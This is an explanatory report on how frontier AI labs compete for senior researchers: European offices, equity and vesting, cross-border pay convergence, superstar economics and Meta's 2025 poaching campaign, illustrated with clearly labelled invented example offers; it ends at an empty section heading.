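# Competition for senior AI researchers and the effect of converging pay across borders

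## Who is competing for whom, and what does their pay consist of?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets its abilities from training. Thousands of processors adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months until it predicts text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains such models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. Each depends on senior researchers, which here means anyone, whether called a researcher or a research engineer, with enough experience to direct a large training run or a research programme.

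Senior AI researchers are few, and the labs bid against each other for them. Most of the labs are headquartered around San Francisco, but in 2026 some advertised salaries in London and Zurich roughly equal to their San Francisco salaries at market exchange rates. That could change where researchers live and which labs keep them. It could also make recruitment harder for public bodies and nonprofits that draw on the same people for safety research, which aims to make AI systems controllable, honest and well understood, and to measure their dangers. Whether and how much this happens depends partly on the pay that advertised salaries exclude, which can be most of what a senior researcher earns.

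### The employers and their European offices

London has the most competitors. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began there and employed about 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI, which then had around 30 researchers in the city, announced that month that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It gave no figures for the investment, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 200 people in London by April, about 60 of them safety researchers, and planned to take office space for around 800.

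Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also trains its own models. Microsoft (2024) announced a London hub for its AI division, and in November 2025 it formed a "superintelligence" team that, according to Fortune (2025), included researchers hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups compete for the same people. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Four of the six "cofounders" who joined later had been his colleagues at DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at $5.1 billion after a first funding round of $1.1 billion, which is enough to make serious offers to researchers.

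AI companies' offices in Zurich can be so small that a few departures could empty one. Google DeepMind's careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, lists Zurich among its locations, along with London and Paris. Anthropic described its Zurich office, under the AI scientist Neil Houlsby, as small and research-focused. OpenAI opened its office there with three researchers from DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, according to heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. By June 2025 all three were leaving for Meta, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a news aggregator. OpenAI was still hiring in Zurich in 2026, but its *Forward Deployed Engineer* advertisement is for a customer-facing post, so it is unclear whether the company still does research in the city. Microsoft also hired from DeepMind to staff a Zurich hub, Fortune (2025) reported.

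In Paris, Meta set up early and now competes with labs founded largely by its former staff. It opened its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) there in 2015. The consultancy Asterès (2025) found that former FAIR staff made up most of the founding teams of Mistral AI, the leading French model developer, and Kyutai, a nonprofit lab. Meta also had AI research teams in London and Zurich (Meta, 2023). In April 2026 it was still advertising a FAIR post in Paris, for work on machines that learn from little data as children do (Meta, *Research Scientist*, 2026). But its commitment to the city now looks weaker. *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026) reports that in November Meta was preparing a voluntary departure plan for up to 100 of its roughly 300 employees in France. Google DeepMind has research and engineering staff at Station F, a Paris campus for start-ups.

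An AI company's Paris office is not always a research office. Anthropic (2025) described its planned Paris office as a hub for commercial growth, policy collaboration and partnerships, and OpenAI's regional managing director is based in its Paris office, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026). A researcher who wants to train frontier models in Paris can choose Mistral or Google DeepMind, and perhaps few others. In London, the same researcher could have four or five employers bidding against each other.

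### What the work is, and why few people have done it

The labs' job advertisements give a fair picture of the work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, a London post, involves designing new model architectures, testing them at small scale, and enlarging the ones that work. A researcher might spend the day inventing something or finding out why the latest version of a model has become worse at a task it used to do well. Anthropic's advertisement for a pre-training post in Zurich (pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) lists preparing large datasets and spreading one training job across thousands of specialised processors. With that many machines, some will fail during the run, so the researcher also designs ways for training to continue.

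Universities teach the theory behind training large language models (LLMs), but they mostly cannot offer experience of a major training run, because very few organisations can pay for one. OpenAI says that a good candidate will have experience of "landing contributions to major LLM training runs". The main places to get that experience are OpenAI and its rivals, which is a large part of why the labs hire from each other.

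Experience also brings judgement that is hard to write down. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) that even the richest labs have only enough computing power for a limited number of experiments, so much depends on someone's sense of which ones are worth running. A researcher who has spent two years inside a lab also remembers the results of costly experiments that competitors have never run. Epoch AI concedes that it knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, and the labs presumably have the same trouble when they decide whom to bid for.

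### A few hundred people or twenty thousand

Estimates of how many people the labs are competing for vary widely. In May 2026 City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* reported that many insiders believe only "a few hundred researchers" can build advanced AI systems at scale. It named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the firms competing for them. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 500, Zeki's number is 40 to 100 times as large.

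The two figures count different people. The insiders judge ability by an unpublished standard, while Zeki counted people by job role. Nolan explained that Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to find research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff" at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff, and it may have missed people about whom little public information exists.

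So the smaller group is not entirely contained in the larger one. Someone in their first research job who runs small experiments is in Zeki's count but almost certainly not among the insiders' few hundred. A research leader whose title is now managerial could be among the few hundred but missing from Zeki's count. Such leaders are not rare. Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described the job as that of a manager, according to Epoch AI. Founders of new companies can also be missing, because the count is limited to ten employers. Senior researchers, meaning people who could direct a large run or programme, probably number more than a few hundred and far fewer than 20,900, but we can't get a more exact figure from either estimate.

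OpenAI has 30 researchers in London. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts its London staff at roughly 200, but that figure also includes engineering, customer support, policy and sales.

### One offer, worked through

Pay at a frontier lab comes in several parts, and an invented offer shows how they fit together. Suppose a lab whose shares do not yet trade on a stock market offers a researcher the following:

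- a base salary of $400,000 a year, the fixed part, paid in cash;
- a bonus of $50,000 a year, also in cash;
- an equity grant of 100,000 shares in the company, which the lab values at $40 each, or $4 million in all.

The shares vest, meaning that ownership passes to the researcher on a schedule, usually on condition of staying employed. In this offer, a quarter of them vest at the end of each of four years. Total compensation per year is the $400,000 base, the $50,000 bonus and the $1 million yearly value of the equity, or $1.45 million.

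Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no open market for them. Some labs therefore run share sales, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price, often with a limit on how much each person may sell. If the company later lists on a stock exchange, there is usually a lock-up period during which insiders may not sell. The table shows the grant through both events, using invented prices.

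| Time | Share price | Shares vested so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $40 | 25,000 | The researcher owns $1 million of shares and cannot sell them |
| End of year 2 | $60 | 50,000 | In a company-run sale the researcher sells 10,000 shares for $600,000 |
| End of year 3 | $80 | 75,000 | The company lists; the 65,000 shares still held are worth $5.2 million, all under lock-up |
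| Six months later | $56 | 75,000 | The lock-up ends; the researcher sells the 65,000 shares for $3.64 million |
| End of year 4 | $56 | 100,000 | The last 25,000 shares vest and sell for $1.4 million |

The equity has brought in $5.64 million before tax, compared with the $4 million in the offer letter. It could as easily have brought in less than $4 million if share prices had been lower. If the researcher had resigned at the end of the second year, they would have forfeited half the grant, worth $3 million at that day's price.

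Anthropic's staff are now in the lock-up period. The company priced its shares at $83 in November, and existing holders sold only 2.4 per cent of the 980 million shares on offer (Anthropic, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50 and the price was $88.30 at the close of the second day, with billions of insiders' shares still locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The company's filing sets a series of dates from which holders may be able to sell, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Holders will get less for their shares if the price drops while they wait. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras had fallen sharply six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Some Anthropic employees had already sold part of their holding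 privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

The value of a million dollars of equity depends partly on how easily employees can sell it. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years, and their employees can generally sell shares soon after they vest. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI was still private in late October, with a listing expected in 2027 (Parekh, 2026), so its staff depend on company-run sales or private buyers.

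### Why headline figures do not compare

A newspaper could truthfully report the invented offer as $400,000 (the base salary), $1.45 million (the yearly total) or $5.8 million (the four-year total at the share price on the day of signing). The highest of these figures is 14.5 times the lowest. A reporter who waited until the researcher had sold all the shares could write $7.44 million.

Published reports mix these measures. The £630,000 in City AM's headline is the top of an advertised annual pay range, before any stock. Epoch AI estimates that the most sought-after researchers receive over $30 million a year, including equity. Its essay also mentions alleged $100 million packages from Meta, without giving the period they cover in that passage. Spread over four years, such a package would come to $25 million a year. The £630,000 and the $100 million are a poor basis for comparing pay in London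 and California, because they differ in what they include, in the kind of person being hired, and possibly in the number of years they cover.

The wording of job advertisements can mislead. Anthropic's Zurich listing on the job board of the investment firm Index Ventures gives an "annual compensation range" but labels the figures "annual salary". The range includes commission only for sales roles. For a researcher, it is a pay band, the lowest and highest base salary for the role, and equity would be extra.

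### Three things "convergence" can mean

The claim that European and American pay is converging can cause the same confusion. Suppose the lab in the example makes a second offer, in London, with a base salary of £320,000. At an invented exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound, that is $400,000, the same as in San Francisco, so advertised salaries have converged. Exchange rates alone could also make them converge. If the pound rose to $1.40, the London salary would be worth $448,000, more than the American one.

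Similar total compensation is a stronger claim. If the London offer had the same bonus but only 50,000 shares, the yearly total would be $950,000, compared with $1.45 million, or about a third less. The two job advertisements would not show this difference. Both comparisons use the market exchange rate, so they concern nominal convergence.

Real convergence means that pay becomes closer in what it will buy after tax. Suppose the two offers now match at $1.45 million in total, and tax takes 45 per cent in London and 40 per cent in San Francisco (rates again invented). The researcher keeps $797,500 in London and $870,000 in San Francisco. If prices were 15 per cent lower in London, however, the London pay would buy what about $938,000 buys in San Francisco, making London the better offer.

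City AM wrote in May 2026 that compensation for top AI engineers in London was "rapidly converging with Silicon Valley levels". The research and engineering figures it printed were for advertised pay without equity, so they are evidence about salaries only. A lab that matched its San Francisco salaries in London would have advertised the same figures even if it halved the share grants.

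## Why do labs pay so much for a few people, and why abroad as well as at home?

Epoch AI estimates that an AI postdoc, a researcher on a short university contract after a doctorate, earns about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at a frontier lab earn about $1 million, and the stars earn over $30 million, or 600 times as much as the postdoc. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI relied on the pay website Levels.fyi for ordinary OpenAI researchers and on news reports for the stars. But the gap is too wide to be an estimation error, and it is hard to believe that anyone is 600 times better at research than a typical postdoc. Economists have an explanation that does not require such a large difference in ability.

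### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the idea in his 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars". Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005) summarises Rosen's view that superstars are more talented than their less successful colleagues, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent. According to Epoch AI, this effect occurs only when one person's work reaches a large market and more work by less talented people is a poor substitute for it.

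Music meets both conditions. A song can reach a hundred million listeners as easily as ten, so a singer whom people slightly prefer can earn far more. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned $5–25 million. A fan who misses a Taylor Swift concert can't make up for it by going to two Ed Sheeran concerts. A plumber can mend only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more. Epoch AI found the same pattern in US wage statistics, where an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

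Poor substitution may not be necessary for Rosen's model to work. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that even without it, more talented people produce more and so earn more in total. In Perri's own model, poor substitution explains why the wage rate also rises more and more steeply with talent.

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Star researchers are also hard to replace because labs can run only a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a lab can run ten at once, and a star would learn something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher would learn something useful from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn the same two things.

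That last assumption matters a lot, because two very good researchers who learned from different experiments would together learn more than the star. In practice, what colleagues learn probably overlaps in part, so a lab can replace some, but not all, of a star's contribution by hiring more people.

### What one per cent is worth

A lab's spending on computing gives a rough idea of the money at stake. In its breakdown of AI companies' spending, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. If a researcher's judgement let the company get the same results with 1 per cent less computing, it would save $41 million a year. A reduction of about 0.73 per cent would cover the cost of a researcher paid $30 million.

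The same calculation shows how a modest difference in ability can lead to a much larger difference in pay. Suppose one candidate would save 3 per cent of the computing and another 4 per cent, and the weaker candidate would accept $1 million. The lab could pay the stronger candidate up to $42 million and be no worse off than if it had hired the weaker one. The stronger candidate is a third better at saving computing but could earn 42 times as much. Whether they get $42 million depends on whether another lab is bidding.

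Smaller developers have less reason to bid for senior researchers. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, a 1 per cent saving would be worth about $1.9 million a year, roughly a twentieth of its value to Anthropic. The same researcher would save Anthropic more because it uses far more computing.

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Those projections implied a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The two measures differ, so the estimate of computing costs may still be right. The $518 billion bill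 presumably covers commitments over many years. One per cent of it would be about $5.2 billion, so using computing well has probably become more valuable since 2025.

A bigger problem is that the calculation attributes the whole saving to one person. Teams produce most improvements, and someone else might have found the same one a little later. If colleagues would have found it three months later, hiring the star saved the lab about $10 million, or three months' worth. The $41 million is more useful for explaining why labs are willing to bid high than for estimating what any particular person is worth.

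### What else the price may include

If the superstar effect explains much of the pay gap, pay is a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI applies this to forecasts of AI that automates AI research. Simulating a top researcher instead of an average one would speed up progress much more if the top researcher really were 100 times better, but perhaps not much more if a small advantage produces most of the pay gap. Economists have studied stars in the arts for decades, but Adler writes that there is still no agreement about the relationship between talent and success.

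Researchers could still differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI notes that a researcher may need several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating thousands of processors, and that the effects of these skills may multiply. Someone 20 per cent better than a colleague at each of five skills would then be about 2.5 times as productive. Such differences would also produce a few very high earners, so the distribution of pay can't show which explanation is right.

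Labs may also pay too much. Epoch AI suggests they may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and competition can make such mistakes expensive. Suppose five labs bid for someone worth $20 million, and they estimate the value at $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30 million. The lab with the highest estimate wins, but it has to outbid the lab that estimated $25 million, so it overpays by at least $5 million even though the average estimate was correct.

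Labs also bid more because they believe they are in a race. Epoch AI describes a possible prize of tens of trillions of dollars a year for automating much of human labour. If a lab thought a researcher would raise its chance of winning $10 trillion by a thousandth of a percentage point, it could justify paying $100 million, the size of the packages Meta allegedly offered in 2025. Nobody can measure so small a change, so this reasoning can support almost any offer. It can also justify spending that does little for society, since raising one lab's chance of winning partly lowers another's. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade slightly faster.

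Labs pay partly for what a recruit remembers of a rival's experiments. That knowledge goes out of date, and a second recruit from the same team adds less of it. It is worth nothing extra to the lab that ran the experiments, which already has the results. Two equally able researchers could therefore get very different offers from the same lab, depending on where they worked before.

Each additional star may also add less value than the one before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree, where each unit of human effort finds a constant share of the apples that remain. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, built the model to study AI agents, and Epoch AI applied it to star researchers. If each star finds 20 per cent of what remains, then out of 100 ideas the first star finds 20,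 the second 16 and the tenth fewer than three. A lab with nine stars should then pay much less for a tenth than it paid for the first.

Epoch AI points out that the result depends on researchers searching independently, while real ones can divide up the work and think differently from each other. It also depends on how a lab values improvements. If the goal is to reduce the cost of training a particular model, each star saves less money than the one before. But labs tend to spend their savings on training a better model. If each star cuts waste by the same percentage, a lab with a fixed computing budget gains about the same from each, so the tenth could be worth as much as the first. Labs still bid for stars when they already have several, which fits this second way of valuing improvements but would also fit overbidding.

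Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model assumes that AI agents can find only the easier improvements. They suggest that pre-training has relatively few of these, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. That would leave the most valuable work to experienced people for now. Epoch AI expects star pay to grow as research turns into managing large numbers of agents. In the apple-picking model, however, each new generation of agents can find harder improvements, which leaves fewer that only people can find.

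### One employer or several

None of this yet explains high pay in London or Zurich. A lab would pay a researcher at most what they are worth to it, and will pay less if it can. In the simplest textbook model, competition between employers forces wages up to the value of what a worker adds. In *Who Set Your Wage?*, Card (2022) writes that economists increasingly agree that real firms have some power to set wages below that value. A lab with no local rivals should have a good deal of this power, unless its staff are willing to move.

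Suppose a researcher in London is worth $2 million a year to any frontier lab. Outside the labs, the best local job pays $250,000. A San Francisco lab would pay $1.45 million, but the researcher has family and friends in London and would give up $300,000 a year to stay. The lowest offer that a London lab can make without losing this person is

lowest acceptable local offer = best US offer − what staying is worth to the researcher

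or $1.15 million. A second lab in London can raise it further, because a researcher who changes employer within the city gives up nothing by leaving home.

| Choices open to the researcher | Lowest offer that keeps them at the first London lab |
|---|---|
| No other lab is hiring, in London or abroad | $250,000 |
| A San Francisco lab offers $1.45 million | $1.15 million |
| A second London lab also offers $1 million | $1.15 million |
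| The second London lab raises its offer to $1.45 million | $1.45 million |

In the second row, the researcher's attachment to London saves the employer $300,000. In the last row, the researcher benefits instead, getting American pay while staying at home. So one lab that pays its American rate in London can remove this saving for every other lab in the city. A second employer that pays local rates changes nothing in this example, because the American offer is still the better alternative.

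People also differ in how much they want to stay. If three equally good researchers value staying at $100,000, $300,000 and $600,000 a year, an offer of $1.15 million keeps the second and third but loses the first. A lab that pays all three the same and wants to keep them all must offer $1.35 million, so the person most willing to leave determines everyone's pay. Someone who would prefer to live in California places a negative value on staying, so the London offer has to be higher than the American one.

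An American offer can raise a researcher's pay in Europe even if the researcher stays, as long as the employer believes they would move. The offer counts only if the researcher could accept it, which for many people depends on a visa.

### Pay scales that cross borders

Pay abroad can also rise because a company ties it to pay at headquarters. Hjort, Li and Sarsons (2025) studied this in *Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals*, using data from a consulting company that sorts its clients' jobs into 309 standard positions. This let them compare the pay of a driver or a human resources director in a foreign office with pay for the same job at headquarters. The data cover the foreign offices of 1,215 multinational employers between 2000 and 2015 and exclude expatriates.

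Among the 80 employers with data for the same job at headquarters and abroad in the same year, foreign staff earned on average 89 per cent of headquarters pay, and 78 per cent in countries poorer than the employer's home country. Changes in pay were much less closely linked than pay levels. With controls for what other multinationals paid in the same city, a 10 per cent rise in pay at headquarters went with a 1.6 per cent rise abroad. The rise abroad was 2.8 per cent for low-skilled jobs and 1.2 per cent for middle- and high-skilled ones.

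This connection could have some other cause, such as new technology that makes all of a company's staff more productive. So Hjort and colleagues looked at minimum wage increases where companies had their headquarters, which raised pay there for reasons outside the companies' control. They compared foreign offices in the same city and found that pay for low-skilled jobs rose by an extra 0.7 per cent when the minimum wage went up at headquarters. Pay for middle- and high-skilled jobs abroad did not respond. They also looked at exchange rates and found that when the home currency gained 10 per cent against the dollar, pay measured in dollars rose by about 6 per cent at headquarters and 0.8 per cent abroad.

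Brazilian employment records show that pay at multinationals' Brazilian offices rose after minimum-wage increases at home, while total employment there hardly changed. Hjort and colleagues conclude that company-wide procedures for setting pay are a more likely explanation than companies moving work abroad and raising pay there because they needed more staff.

These results suggest only a weak link between senior AI researchers' pay at home and abroad. If a lab raised San Francisco salaries by 50 per cent and behaved like the average employer of high-skilled staff in this study, its London salaries would rise by about 6 per cent. That would not equalise pay while American pay was climbing fast. But the study's high-skilled jobs, such as senior lawyer and regional office manager, usually depend on local knowledge much more than training a model does.

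In *Global Managers, Local Workers*, Minni (2024) found the opposite pattern by skill in the 2015–2021 personnel records of one multinational with about 124,000 employees in over 100 countries. Pay that was 10 per cent higher at headquarters went with pay that was 3.3 per cent higher abroad, and the link was more than twice as strong for managers as for manual workers. Managers' pay also varied least between countries. Minni suggests several possible reasons: managers can move abroad more easily, good ones are scarce, local pay information is costly to gather, and staff resent unequal pay for similar work. At least the first two apply to senior researchers, so this company may be a better guide to the labs than the average of 1,215 employers. But it is only one company, and it makes consumer goods or similar products, which "billions of people" use every day.

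Some firms go further and pay the same everywhere. In *National Wage Setting*, Hazell, Patterson and colleagues (2024) examined American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. When a firm advertised the same job in different places, the pay was identical in 40–50 per cent of cases. Few advertisements state an exact wage, so the economists also checked earnings records, which suggested that uniform pay was about as common.

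The researchers used the boom and bust in oil and other natural resources to test whether firms were following a rule. A boom raises wages in Houston, for example, but gives a retailer no direct reason to pay more in New York. In jobs that had previously paid the same in both kinds of place, a 1 per cent wage rise in the affected area led to a 0.83 per cent rise elsewhere in the firm. Jobs that had paid different amounts showed no such effect.

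Hazell and colleagues also surveyed human resources managers about uniform pay. The managers most often put hiring in a national labour market among their top three reasons for it. Nearly 40 per cent listed fairness within the firm, and around 35 per cent listed the cost of working out local wages. Jobs that people can do remotely were more likely to have uniform pay. However, by a rough calculation, the typical job with a national wage would be 3.6 per cent more profitable if the firm adjusted pay to each place, unless uniform pay itself makes staff more productive.

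The study covers only the United States, where workers need no visa to change cities and every office pays in dollars. But its theoretical section explains how a firm that sells the same product everywhere can end up paying equal wages without a rule requiring it, provided that its bargaining power is also the same in each place. This matters for AI labs because a better training method is worth the same to a lab whether someone finds it in Zurich or San Francisco. So equal salaries in two places don't prove that a lab has a policy of equal pay.

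### A share has one price

Equity narrows pay gaps even if a lab sets salaries city by city, because a share is worth the same everywhere before tax. Suppose a lab pays a base salary of $400,000 in San Francisco and the equivalent of $250,000 in London, with 25,000 shares vesting each year in both places. At $40 a share, total pay is $1.4 million in San Francisco and $1.25 million in London. The London salary is 37.5 per cent lower, but total pay is only 11 per cent lower.

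If the share price doubles, the totals become $2.4 million and $2.25 million, and the gap shrinks to 6 per cent without the lab deciding to give London staff a raise. If the price falls to $20 a share, the gap widens to 17 per cent.

This depends on London staff getting as many shares as San Francisco staff. If they get half as many, their total pay is $750,000 at $40 a share, 46 per cent less than in San Francisco. If the share price then doubles, the gap widens slightly to 48 per cent. As the price rises, the ratio of total pay approaches the ratio of the share grants, so pay approaches equality only if the grants are equal.

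Shares made up about two-thirds of pay at OpenAI's British arm in 2025. Its accounts record £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares for 110 employees, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a Guardian report. The average package was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million a year earlier. Pay varied widely, with AI researchers receiving the most, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026).

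A rising valuation could explain much of the doubling, but so could larger grants or a higher proportion of researchers on the staff. The figures show that the total pay of OpenAI's London staff depends more on the size of the grant than on differences in base salary, but they don't show whether Londoners got as many shares as colleagues in San Francisco.

### Which explanation fits the labs

London offers good evidence for local competition. Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding there at the same time, which is squeezing local start-ups, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). One start-up, Jack & Jill, raised its minimum salary for engineers from £240,000 to £360,000, as its co-founder explains in *Why London's AI engineers are worth £360,000+* (Mehan, 2026). The co-founder's article is also an advertisement for recruits, but a London start-up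 has no San Francisco pay scale to copy, so competition for staff is the most natural explanation for the 50 per cent rise.

Some labs advertise roughly their San Francisco salaries in both London and Zurich. Local competition explains this less well in Zurich, where far fewer labs do research. If local rivals were the main reason for high pay, a lab should be able to pay clearly less in Zurich than in San Francisco. The labs may use a common pay scale, or they may believe that researchers in Zurich are ready to leave for California. High Swiss wages may also play a part.

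A common pay scale is hard to distinguish from a response to American offers, since a lab may adopt the scale because its researchers are mobile. Managers gave Hazell and colleagues that reason more often than any other. If American offers became harder to accept, for example because of stricter visa rules, that could help distinguish the two explanations. A lab that was only responding to those offers could then let European pay fall behind, while a lab with a fixed scale would keep it level. Paris is another possible test, because fewer frontier labs hire researchers there, but a lab with a worldwide scale would still pay its San Francisco rate.

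## How do labs recruit senior researchers and discourage them from leaving?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab usually gives up unvested shares, so a rival has to make up their value before its offer amounts to a raise. The current employer can respond with more money or, in some countries, rely on a contract that delays the move.

### Meta's 2025 campaign

In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to staff a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, largely by hiring from competitors. Meta started with the leaders, investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, to bring in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Zuckerberg also agreed to buy the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who had run the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence.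 Both then joined Meta.

Zuckerberg then drew up a wish list of researchers and visited some of them at home, sometimes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Meta approached staff at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. Its offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares that recruits would forfeit. The cash gave Meta an advantage over employers whose shares were not publicly traded, because recruits could spend it at once.

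The best-known figure from the campaign is $100 million, and Meta and OpenAI disagree about what it referred to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size and that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a company meeting that Altman was "just being dishonest". Bosworth objected largely to the suggestion that everyone was getting such offers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. He told employees that some new hires had received offers of $100 million, but as total compensation rather than a signing bonus, Wired reported.

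A Meta executive has confirmed the sum for a few people, but the signing bonuses remain in dispute. According to Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, Wired reported four-year packages worth as much as $300 million, with over $100 million of that in the first year. It also reported at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Wired named no source for these figures. If they are right, the largest package would leave less than $200 million for the last three years, or an average of under $67 million a year. Paying so much early makes an offer easier to accept but leaves less money to keep the recruit later.

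Altman's claim about OpenAI's best people soon looked doubtful. *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported that some OpenAI researchers had accepted Meta's offers by the end of June, including the three who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also joined Meta. Bosworth said that those who refused did so because Altman had been making counteroffers.

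Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, for $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg. Apple declined to match the offer. Fortune (2025) compared it with Meta's pay for mid-level to senior research scientists, which ranged from $305,000 to $581,000 a year. Meta has not published the terms, but if Pang's package covered four years, it came to $50 million a year, about 86 times the top of that range.

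Andrew Tulloch, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, turned down an offer from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta disputed the newspaper's description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, on terms that neither side has made public.

Several of Meta's best-known recruits did not stay long. Jiahui Yu, one of 11 key hires named in a July 2025 memo by Zuckerberg, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 14 months to found a company. Pang had already left, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). The headline's figure of 700 million yuan (about $100 million) for recruiting Yu is only an inference from his importance to the group. Tulloch's departure followed in September. He had delayed it until Meta launched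 its Muse models and assistant, according to a person briefed on the matter who is cited in Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

Yu's team released an image model, a video model and Muse Spark, which handles several kinds of input, within those 14 months, so these hires were not necessarily failures. If Meta needed to catch up fast, it may have been paying for a year of someone's work. Still, the departures suggest that a very large pay package can attract researchers more easily than it can keep them for long.

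Meta was still recruiting in August 2026, when it hired Luke Metz from OpenAI. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned early in 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), so the move to Meta was his third change of employer in about two years.

### Hiring a whole team

A researcher's results depend on the people around them, so a lab that hires one person may get less than it expected. Hiring several colleagues together avoids some of this loss. It also makes the move easier for the researchers, who don't have to leave their collaborators behind.

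Murati hired 20 of Thinking Machines' 60-person team from OpenAI before announcing the company in February 2025, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told candidates that xAI's shares had more room to grow.

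A start-up's team is harder to hire directly because its founders have investors who expect a return. A larger company can instead pay the start-up for a licence to its technology and employ the people it wants. The investors get money, the founders get new jobs, and the start-up continues with its remaining staff. The larger company also avoids an acquisition, which can be slower and may need approval from competition authorities.

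In 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google paid more than $2 billion to get Shazeer and part of the team, and in June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google had kept him for less than two years, but it still had the licence and possibly other members of the team, so the $2 billion was not only for Shazeer.

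Meta's investment in Scale AI was similar, except that Meta got a stake in the company. In both cases, much of the money went to a company and its shareholders, so salary comparisons can greatly understate how much a lab spends on recruitment.

### Counteroffers, vesting and share sales

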